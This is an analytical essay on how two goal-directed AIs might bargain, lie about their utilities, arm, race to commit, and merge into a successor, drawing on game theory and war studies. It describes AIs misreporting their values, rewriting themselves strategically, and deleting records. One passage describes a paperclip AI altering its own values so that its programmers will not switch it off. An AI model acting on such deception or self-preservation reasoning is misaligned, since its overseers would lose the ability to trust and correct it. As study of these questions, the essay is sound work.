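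The lie works because an agent with diminishing returns gets most of its satisfaction from the first part of the resources, so giving the rest to the other agent lowers the product of the gains only a little. By claiming x, A makes its last units look as valuable as its first. More generally, if A claims x to the power p and B claims 1−x to the power q, A gets a share of p/(p+q). A higher p therefore helps A whatever B claims, so A can choose the best lie without knowing anything about B.

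Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved the general result that when two agents divide a single good under Nash's rule, each does best to claim as little aversion to risk as it can. An agent with diminishing returns is averse to risk, so if neither may claim to like risk, both claim constant returns and they split the good equally.

This result isn't obviously bad. If B's returns really are constant, honest reports give A only a third of the resources. A can raise its share to half by lying, and B has nothing left to exaggerate. No resources are wasted, but the split no longer depends on what the agents are really like.

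Lying does more damage when the fallback is a war. Suppose A would win a war that destroys nothing with probability 0.6. If A alone lies, its share rises from 61 to 73 percent. If both lie and claim constant returns, the merger appears to offer them nothing over war, because an agent with constant returns values a 60 percent chance of everything as much as a certain 60 percent. Yet a 60-40 split would actually give them utilities of 0.77 and 0.63, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 from fighting.

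With several goods, the agents can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) showed that any outcome of a market in which both agents have equal incomes and trade according to their true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they choose which utilities to report. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

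In an earlier example, half of the resources were better suited to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. With equal incomes, each side would buy the half that suits it. In Sobel's game, they can get the same result by both claiming that the two halves are equally useful to them and letting a tie-breaking rule give each side the half it actually prefers.

So if both sides lie well, the outcome may depend mostly on what they own, and not much on which rule they agreed on. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends Sobel's result to agents who bring their own goods, where the market starts from those holdings. Kıbrıs also warns that the game has other equilibria, some of them wasteful.

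Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, objects to the assumption behind these results that an agent willing to lie would go no further than claiming constant returns. A could claim a utility of x³, so that any share short of nearly everything appears to be worth little to it. If both agents do this, no split gives both of them as much claimed utility as a coin toss for the whole universe, so they toss the coin. Each then has a true expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.71.

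Neither party can gain by backing down alone. With fallbacks of zero, Nash's rule always gives each party at least half of its maximum claimed utility, and B's claimed utility reaches half of its maximum only when B has 79 percent of the resources. That would leave A with 21 percent, which is worth 0.45 to A, so A prefers the coin flip.

Gómez's results imply that, for agents like A and B, any split that gives each agent between 25 and 75 percent can be an equilibrium, and whoever can announce a claim first and stick to it has the advantage. A could announce a utility function that reaches half its maximum at 74 percent. B's best response is then a claim that gets it the other 26 percent, which is worth 0.51 to B, slightly more than the coin toss.

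### When the successor acts on the lie

A party that lies in an ordinary bargain can still use its share as it likes, but after a merger the successor acts on the utility function that the party reported. Suppose A has falsely claimed constant returns and the successor has set aside half the resources for paperclips. The successor then gets a chance to double that stock or lose it all, at odds very slightly better than even. It takes the gamble, which is worth only about 0.5 to A, although keeping the stock was worth 0.71.

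Gómez proved that if both sides lie, the frontier they claim is a straight line in any equilibrium where their claims lead to a bargain rather than a coin toss. Weights alone then can't reliably hold the successor to an even split, as in the earlier case of flat frontiers. A and B would have to write the split into the successor directly, and the successor would still have the wrong attitude to risk.

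This gives merging agents a reason to be honest that ordinary traders lack, though it may not be enough. A gains 11 percentage points of utility from its lie immediately, and loses from it only if the successor faces a gamble where the lie leads it to choose badly for A.

No change of rule removes the temptation entirely. Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that any rule that is efficient and treats symmetric situations symmetrically will sometimes reward a lie. The proof uses two situations:

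1. Xavier and Yvonne can choose outcomes worth (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.95, 0.95), with Xavier's utility first, or two worse ones worth (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). An efficient, symmetric rule chooses (0.95, 0.95). Yvonne now claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to her. If the rule responds with a lottery between it and her favorite, she gains. To make her lie useless, the rule has to stay with the disputed outcome or move toward Xavier's favorite.
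2. In the other situation, the outcomes are worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the rule chooses (0.55, 0.55). Xavier claims that the last two are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to him. The reported numbers are now exactly the same as after Yvonne's lie, so the rule has to give the same answer. That answer is worth at least 0.6 to Xavier, so his lie pays.

Armstrong confirmed in the comments that the liar needs to know the other side's utilities and the available options. The proof also doesn't apply to inefficient rules. If a coin toss decides who chooses the outcome, nobody gains by lying, but A and B get 0.5 each instead of 0.71. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong calls using only rules that are hard to exploit "the counsel of despair", because it gives up most of the gains from trade. The obvious alternative is to find out what the other side really values.

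### Changing the values themselves

Two AIs that can inspect each other's code might manage that, but A could make its lie true by rewriting itself before the inspection to value x instead of √x. It would then get 67 percent of the resources, which would be a good deal by its old values, apart from its new willingness to gamble.

A could also build a successor that would rather have no deal than any deal that could leave paperclips with less than 80 percent, and give it everything A owns. If B then refuses to merge, the two sides get the guarded peace from the earlier examples, which is worth 0.3 to each. Accepting 20 percent is worth 0.45 to B, so B accepts if it considers only the choice in front of it.

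The usual reply is that B should bargain with a modified agent as if it still had its original values, and with a newly built agent as if it had its creator's. B would then offer the tough successor the same even split it would have offered A. The successor would refuse and both sides would get 0.3, but if A expected this, it would have no reason to build the successor. With these numbers, A has reason to build it only if A thinks the probability that B will give in is above 69 percent.

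To follow this policy, B has to know A's history as well as its present code. B might know this if both AIs were developed in human institutions that leak information and keep logs of everything the AIs ever thought. B probably wouldn't know it if they came from different galaxies, and A could delete the records after replacing itself.

It is also unclear how B should treat changes in A's goals that had nothing to do with bargaining. If A sincerely gave up paperclips for staples a thousand years ago, offering A paperclips now helps no one. B has to judge why A changed, and A has an incentive to invent an innocent explanation.

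A strategic change of values need not be hostile. A paperclip AI that expects its programmers to switch it off might rewrite itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, because the programmers wouldn't believe a mere promise. Its old self could approve of the change, since an AI that cares half as much about paperclips makes more of them than one that has been switched off.

### Buying a weapon to bargain with

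A party can also improve its terms by making the other side's fallback worse. Suppose A and B each start with a fallback of 0.3, and each can buy a device that would cut the other's fallback to zero. Buying the device lowers its owner's utility by 0.05, whether or not they merge. If only A buys one, Nash's rule gives A 62 percent of the resources. If both buy one, the split is even again. The table shows A's utility and then B's, after subtracting 0.05 from the utility of each party that bought a device.

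| | B doesn't buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't buy | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.74 |
| A buys | 0.74, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.66 |

Buying is better for each side whatever the other does, so both buy and end up with 0.66 instead of 0.71. They then merge peacefully on the same terms they would have agreed to without the devices, so what they spent on them is wasted. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which a merger was supposed to solve, but it arises before the merger.

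How heavily the parties arm depends on the bargaining rule they expect to use. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two agents who dispute a piece of land. Each divides its labor between producing goods and making guns, and more guns give it a better chance of winning a fight. After seeing how many guns each has, the agents divide the land by a rule they both knew beforehand.

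They compare the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with a third rule, equal sacrifice, under which both parties fall short of their best possible outcome by the same amount. Identical agents make the most guns under the egalitarian solution and the fewest under equal sacrifice. They always split the land evenly, so the guns are wasted, and both agents are best off under equal sacrifice. Nash's rule was too difficult to compare analytically, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky.

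This is because the two solutions distribute the losses and benefits from a gun differently. Under the egalitarian solution, both agents lose because the gun uses up resources and shrinks the gain they divide, but only its owner gets a larger claim. Under equal sacrifice, the owner loses directly because the gun lowers the owner's best possible outcome, and benefits only indirectly because the gun also lowers the other agent's.

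The ranking is the same for A and B. The table shows what the device would do for A under each rule and the highest price at which it would be worth buying.

| Rule | A's share if only A has the device | Highest price if B has none | Highest price if B has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 71% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Nash | 62% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 59% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| ROSE | 55% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
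| Equal sacrifice | 53% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a price of 0.05, both sides arm under the first three rules and neither arms under the last two. This is a better argument for ROSE than any argument about whether threats are fair, because it should appeal to two selfish agents who are equally good at making weapons.

A threat-resistant rule should appeal much less to an agent that is better at making threats. Anbarci and colleagues found numerically that when the agents differ substantially, there may be no rule that both prefer. The parties must also expect the rule before they arm. If A and B build their devices first and discuss rules afterwards, the rule saves none of the resources they used.

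Anbarci and colleagues suggest this may be why governments condemn threats while continuing to arm. The condemnations look hypocritical, but if they help maintain a norm of ignoring threats, all governments may buy fewer weapons than they otherwise would.

### Pricing in the arms race

One advocate of AI mergers has replied to this worry that the AIs never need to build the weapons. If both can predict how an arms race would go and what resources it would use up, they can factor the prediction into the deal and skip the race.

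This works very well in the symmetric case. A and B both foresee that they would buy devices and then split the resources evenly, so they split them evenly now and save 0.05 each.

If only A could build the device, they would also save its cost, but B would still have to give up resources because of a weapon that doesn't exist. A can expect 0.74 from buying the device and then bargaining, so it won't accept less than 54 percent of the resources today. B can expect 0.62, so it won't give up more than 62 percent. Applying Nash's rule to that range gives A about 58 percent. The reply therefore answers the complaint that bargaining is wasteful, but not that power decides the terms.

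It also assumes that the AIs meet before they arm, and that neither can arm faster than they can sign. An AI that only suspects it will meet another someday has to decide alone whether to arm. If it expects the other to be unarmed, buying the device in advance is the better choice when it thinks a meeting is more than 63 percent likely. If it expects the other to be armed, the threshold is 56 percent. If both buy the device, they have already spent the money by the time they meet, so merging can no longer spare them the arms race.

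The incentive to arm continues during the talks, because A gains by building a new device at any point before they sign. They could agree at the outset to ignore anything built after that day, but B would have to honor this agreement with A's new device pointed at it. The same difficulty arises in bargaining with a modified agent as if it had its old values.

So parties who expect to need a deal have reason to make it early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which powers such as the US and China agree to share some future resources while both are still unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. This uncertainty makes agreement easier because neither side yet knows that it could hold out for more. But the parties must already know who their rivals are and be able to make commitments that bind whatever they later become. The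 scenario relies partly on AI to make such commitments possible.

### The race to commit first

A party can also use its ability to make binding commitments to force concessions. Suppose A irrevocably commits to refusing anything below 80 percent, and B finds out before making any commitment of its own. B accepts the remaining 20 percent, because that is worth 0.45 to it and no deal is worth only 0.3. A gains more than the device would have brought it, without having to build anything.

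B could do the same. The table shows their utilities, assuming they otherwise split evenly and two clashing commitments prevent a merger.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| A commits to 80% | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.30 |

This is a game of Chicken, so neither option is always best. If A and B must choose without seeing each other's choice, and neither has any advantage, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 0.56. They then clash 31 percent of the time, and their expected utility is 0.56, well below what they would get if both bought devices.

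Larger demands make the outcome much worse. If the parties can commit to demanding 90 percent, one that gives in gets 0.32, hardly more than the 0.3 it would get from a clash, so it has little reason to avoid one. Each then commits with probability 0.94, they clash 88 percent of the time, and they lose almost all the gain from merging.

Each side can avoid this gamble by committing first, as long as the other side notices. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents that judge actions only by their consequences will therefore want to commit as soon as possible. It describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anybody who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. But an agent in a hurry commits before it knows what the other side has done, so the two sides can make incompatible commitments even if neither is greedy. For example,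 one AI might commit to Nash's rule and another to Kalai-Smorodinsky. In the earlier example with one armed side, those rules differ by only 3 percent of the resources, but two rigid commitments would still prevent the merger.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect greedy commitments from a merger in particular. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies players who can pay to commit to a share of a surplus and both get nothing if their demands clash. If they bargain only once, players who commit always demand the whole surplus. If they bargain repeatedly, and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next round, there are equilibria in which patient players make fair demands in almost every period and waste very little.

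A complete merger happens only once. A and B might do better to merge in stages, pooling a small part of their resources first and treating that split as the starting point for the rest. The model doesn't quite cover this, because its players receive a new surplus every period forever, whereas A and B would eventually reach the last stage.

Many people find commitment races hard to accept, partly because they favor whoever thinks least before acting. The natural response is to refuse to reward commitments made to exploit you. If enough agents do this, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights and might stop being worthwhile. Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers has the same purpose. But this response has been hard to develop into a general decision theory, and it requires B to distinguish a commitment made for leverage from a sincere belief that 80 percent is fair.

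### Conditional commitments and readable code

The commitments so far have been unconditional. A conditional commitment depends on the other side's commitments, as in "I won't arm if you have promised the same". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) credits Kalai and colleagues (2010) with showing that such promises can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but notes that the agents have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

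AIs that can read each other's code can stop the arms race with a very simple program, provided it takes control before either of them has armed. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both let this program decide whether to buy the device, neither buys one. If A submits anything else, B buys a device and A is worse off than before.

It doesn't settle the demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

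Suppose each side believes that the other's program will probably insist on its favorite slot but give way to a program that never yields. Each then does best to submit a program that never yields. Both do so, and there is no meeting. The two sides could read all of each other's code, but each had guessed wrong about the other's program when it chose its own.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from program games like this one and relaxes several of their assumptions. It doesn't predict that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium, so even very capable agents could still make mistaken guesses of this kind.

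The remedy in the paper on program games is renegotiation. Each program has a default demand and a set of outcomes it would accept if the defaults clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each program's set has to depend on the other program. Otherwise, a player that adds a modest outcome to its set might end up with that outcome against an opponent that would have conceded more.

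Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees each player at least its worst efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1 each, the same as in slot 3. Renegotiating up to the minimum doesn't weaken a player's bargaining position, because the other side gets no more than it would from its own worst efficient outcome. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. The paper also proves that players can end up with only this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

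For A and B, the floor may be very low. When two parties divide a resource finely, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing, so the floor doesn't help a party with a fallback of 0.3. The floor is useful only if something limits the demands. If neither could ask for more than 80 percent, each would be sure of at least 20 percent, and they would lose much less in a clash.

A and B could instead sign a joint commitment before either makes a demand. Theorems about such commitments typically show that the players can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the players must still agree on one of these outcomes, though they may disagree about what would happen without a deal. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then no compromise looks attractive to both. A driver may also feign this expectation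 to get better terms. Parties can therefore misreport their beliefs about what would happen without a deal, as well as their utilities.

Safe Pareto improvements avoid this dispute, but early commitments can spoil them too. In the scheme with an outside investor, the players must not commit to any strategy before they sell their promise, because a player who had already made a bad result more likely could get a higher price for the promise.

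Another proposal deals with the race itself by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that choice on what the others have decided. If A and B had both demanded 80 percent, they would have time to notice the conflict before their demands became binding. But the delay can start new races over the confirmations, and it helps only if both AIs adopt it before either has made a commitment it can't take back.

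## What a merger saves compared with fighting or trading

A and B may waste a lot on weapons and rigid demands before they merge, but staying apart wastes resources too. In the guarded peace of the earlier examples, 82 percent of the resources go into guarding and only 9 percent go to each side's goal, which gives each a utility of 0.3. An even merger is worth 0.71 to each, so the negotiations would have to use up 82 percent of everything A and B own before merging became no better than the guarded peace. A race to commit to 90 percent demands comes close to wasting that much, but ordinary haggling should waste far less. People who favor merging can therefore admit that it only moves the bargaining, and still argue that the bargaining becomes less wasteful.

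### One negotiation or many

| | What the parties have to settle | How often | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Nothing, if they fight to the end | Once | Whatever the fighting destroys, and the risk of losing everything |
| Trade | The terms of each exchange | Every time they deal | Haggling, enforcement, missed deals and continued guarding |
| Merger | The weights, the scales, the fallback and the successor's design | Once | One hard negotiation, one inspection, and no way to correct bad terms |

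Dai's case for merging depends on the fact that traders have to agree on terms and watch each other for as long as they do business, while merging AIs check their successor only once, when they build it.

Suppose each round of trade uses up 2 percent of what the two sides have left, and a merger uses up 10 percent once. Trade uses up less in total for the first five rounds. After a hundred rounds, the traders have 13 percent of their resources left, and the merged agent still has 90 percent.

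A merger could easily lose more than 10 percent, though. It decides everything at once, so each side has more reason to hold out over the terms of a merger than over the price of one shipment of wire. Traders who strike a bad bargain can also do better next time. Two AIs that expect to deal with each other only a few times should probably trade.

All of the advantage comes from avoiding these costs. One critic called such a merger equivalent to Coasean efficiency, the outcome economists expect when people can bargain and enforce their deals at no cost. Under those conditions, A and B would reach the Pareto frontier by trading, and a merger would save them nothing.

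Dai also considered minds that can't merge. Each could rewrite itself to maximize the same combined function. Dai thought this should work just as well as merging if they could verify and enforce the change, perhaps with a trusted third party's help. Groups might keep combining this way until only two were left, with nobody outside them to act as the third party.

### Whether enforcement is the bigger obstacle

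In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that people would cooperate much more if they didn't have to bargain over how to split the benefits, and that AIs will face the same obstacle. Another replied that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, infighting and red tape, and nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone agrees to stop. Academics often chase publications instead of working on the most important problems, because an agreement to reward publications is much easier to enforce than one to reward important work.

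The participant who worried about bargaining offered three counterexamples: two kids fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. But war may depend on enforcement as well. Suppose a strong country would have a 90 percent chance of conquering a weak one, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if the strong country lost the roll, it would attack anyway, so the weak country's chance of being conquered would rise from 90 to 99 percent. The weak country should refuse to roll unless something can enforce the result.

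This is a good argument that many bargains aren't worth making until the parties can enforce them, but it doesn't show that bargaining is easy once they can. The people in a company have already agreed on wages and positions, so most of what remains is enforcement, whereas two AIs with the universe to divide have no such agreement to start from.

### Why rational states fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined why rational leaders might fight a costly war when some settlement would leave both sides better off. He found three explanations logically sound: the sides may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. An enforceable merger deals well with the last two.

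Commitment problems can cause a war even between sides that agree on all the facts. Suppose A would win a costless war with probability 0.5 today and 0.95 next year, and almost all the resources will still be usable then. If B waits, Nash's rule will give it about 4 percent next year, which is worth 0.2 to B, while fighting today is worth 0.5 to it. A would like to promise B better treatment, but next year A will have no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks. In Fearon's account of such preventive wars, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. If A and B merge now, the successor will carry out the terms they agree on today, and both prefer any split between 25 and 75 percent to fighting now.

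An advantage from attacking first has a similar effect. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.8. Each side will hold back only if it has at least 64 percent of the resources, so no division keeps the peace. Yet both would much prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same moment. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. Once A and B have merged, neither can attack the other, but they have to transfer their resources without making an attack worthwhile at any point. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace by themselves. European leaders don't seem to have thought they were even in July 1914.

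Fearon was less convinced that indivisible stakes explain wars. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the immediate dispute was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. But the loser of a lottery may fight anyway, as Clifton points out with the example of two countries that both want a holy site. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A merger can solve it if A and B hand over their resources before the draw, because the loser then has nothing to fight with.

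These benefits may arrive too late to prevent a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI is developed. States facing that risk can't merge in Dai's sense, and the first advanced AIs might not be able to either.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), Clifton warns that advanced AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design a complete successor or inspect an opponent. Even AIs that could build more transparent successors might put it off, because the work could be slow enough to leave them at a critical disadvantage. Becoming only somewhat better at making credible commitments could also make matters worse, because AIs may then make more threats, and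 the losses from carrying them out could grow.

### When both sides expect to win

Private information is harder for a merger to deal with, because it gets in the way before there is any agreement to enforce. Suppose A thinks it would win a costless war with probability p, and B thinks B would win with probability q. A share x is worth √x to A, so A wants at least p² of the resources. By the same reasoning, B wants at least q². Some split satisfies both only if

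p² + q² ≤ 1

If they are equally optimistic, the limit on each side's estimate of its chance of winning is the square root of one half, or about 71 percent. When each thinks it has an 80 percent chance, each insists on at least 64 percent of the resources. No split is then acceptable to both, so the merger fails for the same reason a peace treaty would, whatever scales or bargaining rule they choose.

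A and B can still reach a deal if both are fairly overconfident. If each puts its own chance of winning at 65 percent, each needs only 42 percent of the resources to accept a deal, because returns are diminishing. If returns were constant and war used up no resources, any overconfidence would rule out an agreement.

An even split also becomes more attractive if both sides expect the war to be destructive. If they expect it to destroy a fifth of the resources, each side can be up to 79 percent confident of victory, rather than 71 percent, and still accept the split. If they expect it to destroy half, the split is as good as war even for a side that is certain of victory.

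Perfectly rational agents should rarely have conflicting estimates. Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that two such agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Agents that are very capable but not perfectly rational could also disagree because the question is hard. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, and nobody has seen a war between advanced AIs.

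The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. If "almost certainly" means 95 percent, two sides with A's and B's utilities would demand 90 percent and 25 percent of the resources, which adds up to more than 100 percent.

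Two sides can still bet when a disagreement like this rules out every fixed split. In the LessWrong discussion, an advocate of mergers suggested that two AIs inclined to fight could hold a simulated war, or a real one in 1 percent of the universe, and commit in advance to accept the result. Suppose A and B each expect to win with probability 0.8, and they agree that the winner of the simulation will get 94 percent of the resources. Each then estimates its expected utility at 0.82, slightly more than the 0.8 it expects from a war that destroys nothing. The successor's weights would depend on the result of the simulation, as the weights in Critch's design depend on evidence.

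Both sides would have to believe that the simulation would have the same outcome as the war. That is hard if A's confidence comes from a secret weapon. If A leaves the weapon out of the simulation, A loses the advantage it was counting on, and if A includes the weapon, B learns of it.

### Proving hidden strength

Japan could not easily have corrected Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, since a weak Japan would have made them too. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have spoiled the plan.

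The advocate of mergers proposed a way for AIs to avoid this dilemma. A claims to have a hidden advantage and asks for a larger share. While A watches, B builds a successor that is visibly committed to giving A more if A can prove its claim. A then reveals its advantage, knowing that B can't use the information and still refuse A the larger share.

For example, suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, but B could defend against the weapon if it knew about it. A refuses an even split, because fighting is worth 0.8 to it and half the resources are worth only 0.71. If A reveals the weapon without first getting a promise from B, B builds the defense and offers an even split again. B could instead commit to giving A 70 percent if an inspection confirms the weapon, and half otherwise. A's utility would then be 0.84 and B's would be 0.55, compared with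 B's true expected utility of 0.2 from war.

Other participants raised several objections:

1. Once B knows that A has some advantage, B can start to look for it or prepare for it, so even the claim gives something away.
2. A's secret might be a way to cheat on commitments, which would undermine the procedure itself.
3. To make its promise visible, B may have to reveal its successor's source code, and with it B's own secrets. Both sides would then have to reveal everything to a neutral arbiter that controlled all the relevant resources. In effect, they would have to merge before they could start bargaining over the merger.
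4. If the sides know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain, they may also be unwilling to commit to an exchange of information.

Clifton suggests that the AIs make copies of themselves, which would inspect one another and send back only what the AIs need to reach a bargain. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about source code, provided neither side can get anything else out of the inspection. It may not work for very large opponents, though. How hard a whole civilization would fight might depend on so many details that the only way to find out would be to run simulations that need a lot of computing power.

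DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) model conditional promises mathematically in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. In their main example, one country offers to divide some territory, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. Only the rival knows whether its army is strong or weak.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and one must make an offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. A strong rival would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A strong rival therefore accepts any offer of at least 0.5, and a weak one accepts 0.2. An offer of 0.5 always avoids war, while an offer of 0.2 keeps an extra 0.3 of the territory if the rival is weak but leads to war if it is strong. The low offer has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a strong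 rival is below 60 percent. If that chance is 40 percent, the countries go to war 40 percent of the time, although both know that war is wasteful.

If the rival could prove its strength without revealing anything else, this problem would disappear. A strong rival would invite inspectors. The other country would then know that any rival that refused inspection was weak, so no uncertainty about strength would remain to cause a fight. Economists call this unraveling.

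DiGiovanni and Clifton stop the unraveling by giving the rival a weak point that inspectors would also find. After an inspection, the other country would raise its offer to 0.5 and then attack the weak point, so a strong rival does better by refusing inspection and fighting.

The remedy is to let the rival reveal its information only if the other side has already committed to a fair offer and promised not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such conditional commitments, every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure without cooperation is an equilibrium. They also describe computer programs that could carry out these commitments by checking what the other side's program would do and revealing information only if it would cooperate.

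This is a strong reply to the objection that agents may be unwilling to exchange information. Agents with these abilities always have an equilibrium in which they avoid war, even when both have dangerous secrets. But there are usually many such equilibria. In the numerical example, a strong rival would accept any offer above 0.5, and the other country would concede up to 0.7 to avoid fighting. They still have to bargain over where between 0.5 and 0.7 to settle, and incompatible commitments could lead to war even if neither side has misjudged the other's strength.

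Some preferences also make war more likely, regardless of what the parties know. Clifton notes that for a spiteful AI, harming its opponent partly offsets its own losses, so it needs a better offer to make peace.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

The parties could avoid many of these difficulties by merging before either has any strength to hide. Suppose A and B both know that one of them will gain an advantage next year that would let it win a costless war with probability 0.95, and that each is equally likely to gain it. If they wait and then apply Nash's rule, the stronger side will get about 96 percent of the resources and the weaker side 4 percent. Waiting therefore gives each an expected utility of 0.59, compared with 0.71 from an even merger today.

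Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements works through a similar case for the US and China. In it, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Guaranteeing both sides that much takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

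The table shows what happens as the odds become less even.

| Chance that the US would win | Surplus from a deal | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 40% | 0.03% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 63% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 879 | 91% | 0.01% |

An even split remains better than the gamble for both countries as long as neither's chance of winning is above about 92 percent.

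The surplus shrinks on average as the parties learn more. Suppose the US has a 90 percent chance of winning today, and news tomorrow is equally likely to change this to 85 or 95 percent. The surplus will then be about 7,484 or 3,688, an average of 5,586, which is less than today's 6,016. Forethought proves that this holds at any starting odds, so both sides should prefer to sign early. If they had to divide the surplus evenly, the leader could have a reason to wait, but the trailing side could offer the leader a larger share to sign now.

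When neither side knows which of them will become strong, the weights depend on each side's chance of becoming strong, not on which side actually does. In the example with A and B, equal chances lead to equal weights. If both know that A will get the advantage, A's weight under Nash's rule is about 0.83.

However, the chance of becoming strong is itself a kind of bargaining power. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of getting next year's advantage because it already has more factories. Waiting is then worth 0.82 to A and 0.36 to B. Both prefer to merge today if A gets between 68 and 87 percent of the resources, and under Nash's rule A gets 78 percent. B does better than it would if it lost the race, but A still gets the larger share because it has more factories.

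Present threats also remain effective. A device that could stop all thumbtack production today makes B's fallback worse today, whatever either side believes about next year. Both sides must also share the uncertainty, because if A secretly knows it is about to pull ahead, it will reject terms that look fair to B, and they will again face the problem of proving hidden strength.

Uncertainty also leaves more to bargain over, because the range of splits that both sides prefer to war is widest when the odds are even. Parties that make a deal early are therefore freer to choose terms that don't simply follow strength, but they also have more to disagree about, though even odds make an equal split an obvious compromise.

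Forethought compares early agreements to Harsanyi's argument about people who choose social arrangements without knowing what position they will have in society. Such people would want to maximize everyone's average utility, because each could turn out to be anyone. Forethought concedes that parties to real deals would be only partly ignorant. A and B are far from Harsanyi's case. A might accept an even split because it doesn't know how strong it will be, but it isn't impartial, because it knows that it wants paperclips and nothing it could learn about its strength would give it a reason to care about thumbtacks.

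An early agreement also needs better enforcement than a late one, because whoever pulls ahead will have a strong reason to break it. Forethought considers several remedies, such as growing at the same pace so that neither side gains a decisive lead, or jointly building an AI-controlled force to uphold the deal. The parties could also merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency. Forethought is unsure whether any of these remedies would work but is more hopeful than not.

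Temporary agreements are easier to accept, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 may have been possible only because it provided for a review after 30 years. But when a temporary agreement runs out, the new terms will reflect whatever power the parties have by then, and they may race to get stronger before then.

A full merger avoids that race by making the early terms permanent. That permanence is also its main danger, because the parties may sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought suggests that they could agree to cancel a deal if a later, wiser AI judged that it had been a mistake from the start. Two countries that still had their own governments could then return to their old positions, but A and B would have to write the cancellation terms into their successor and decide in advance what each would get back.
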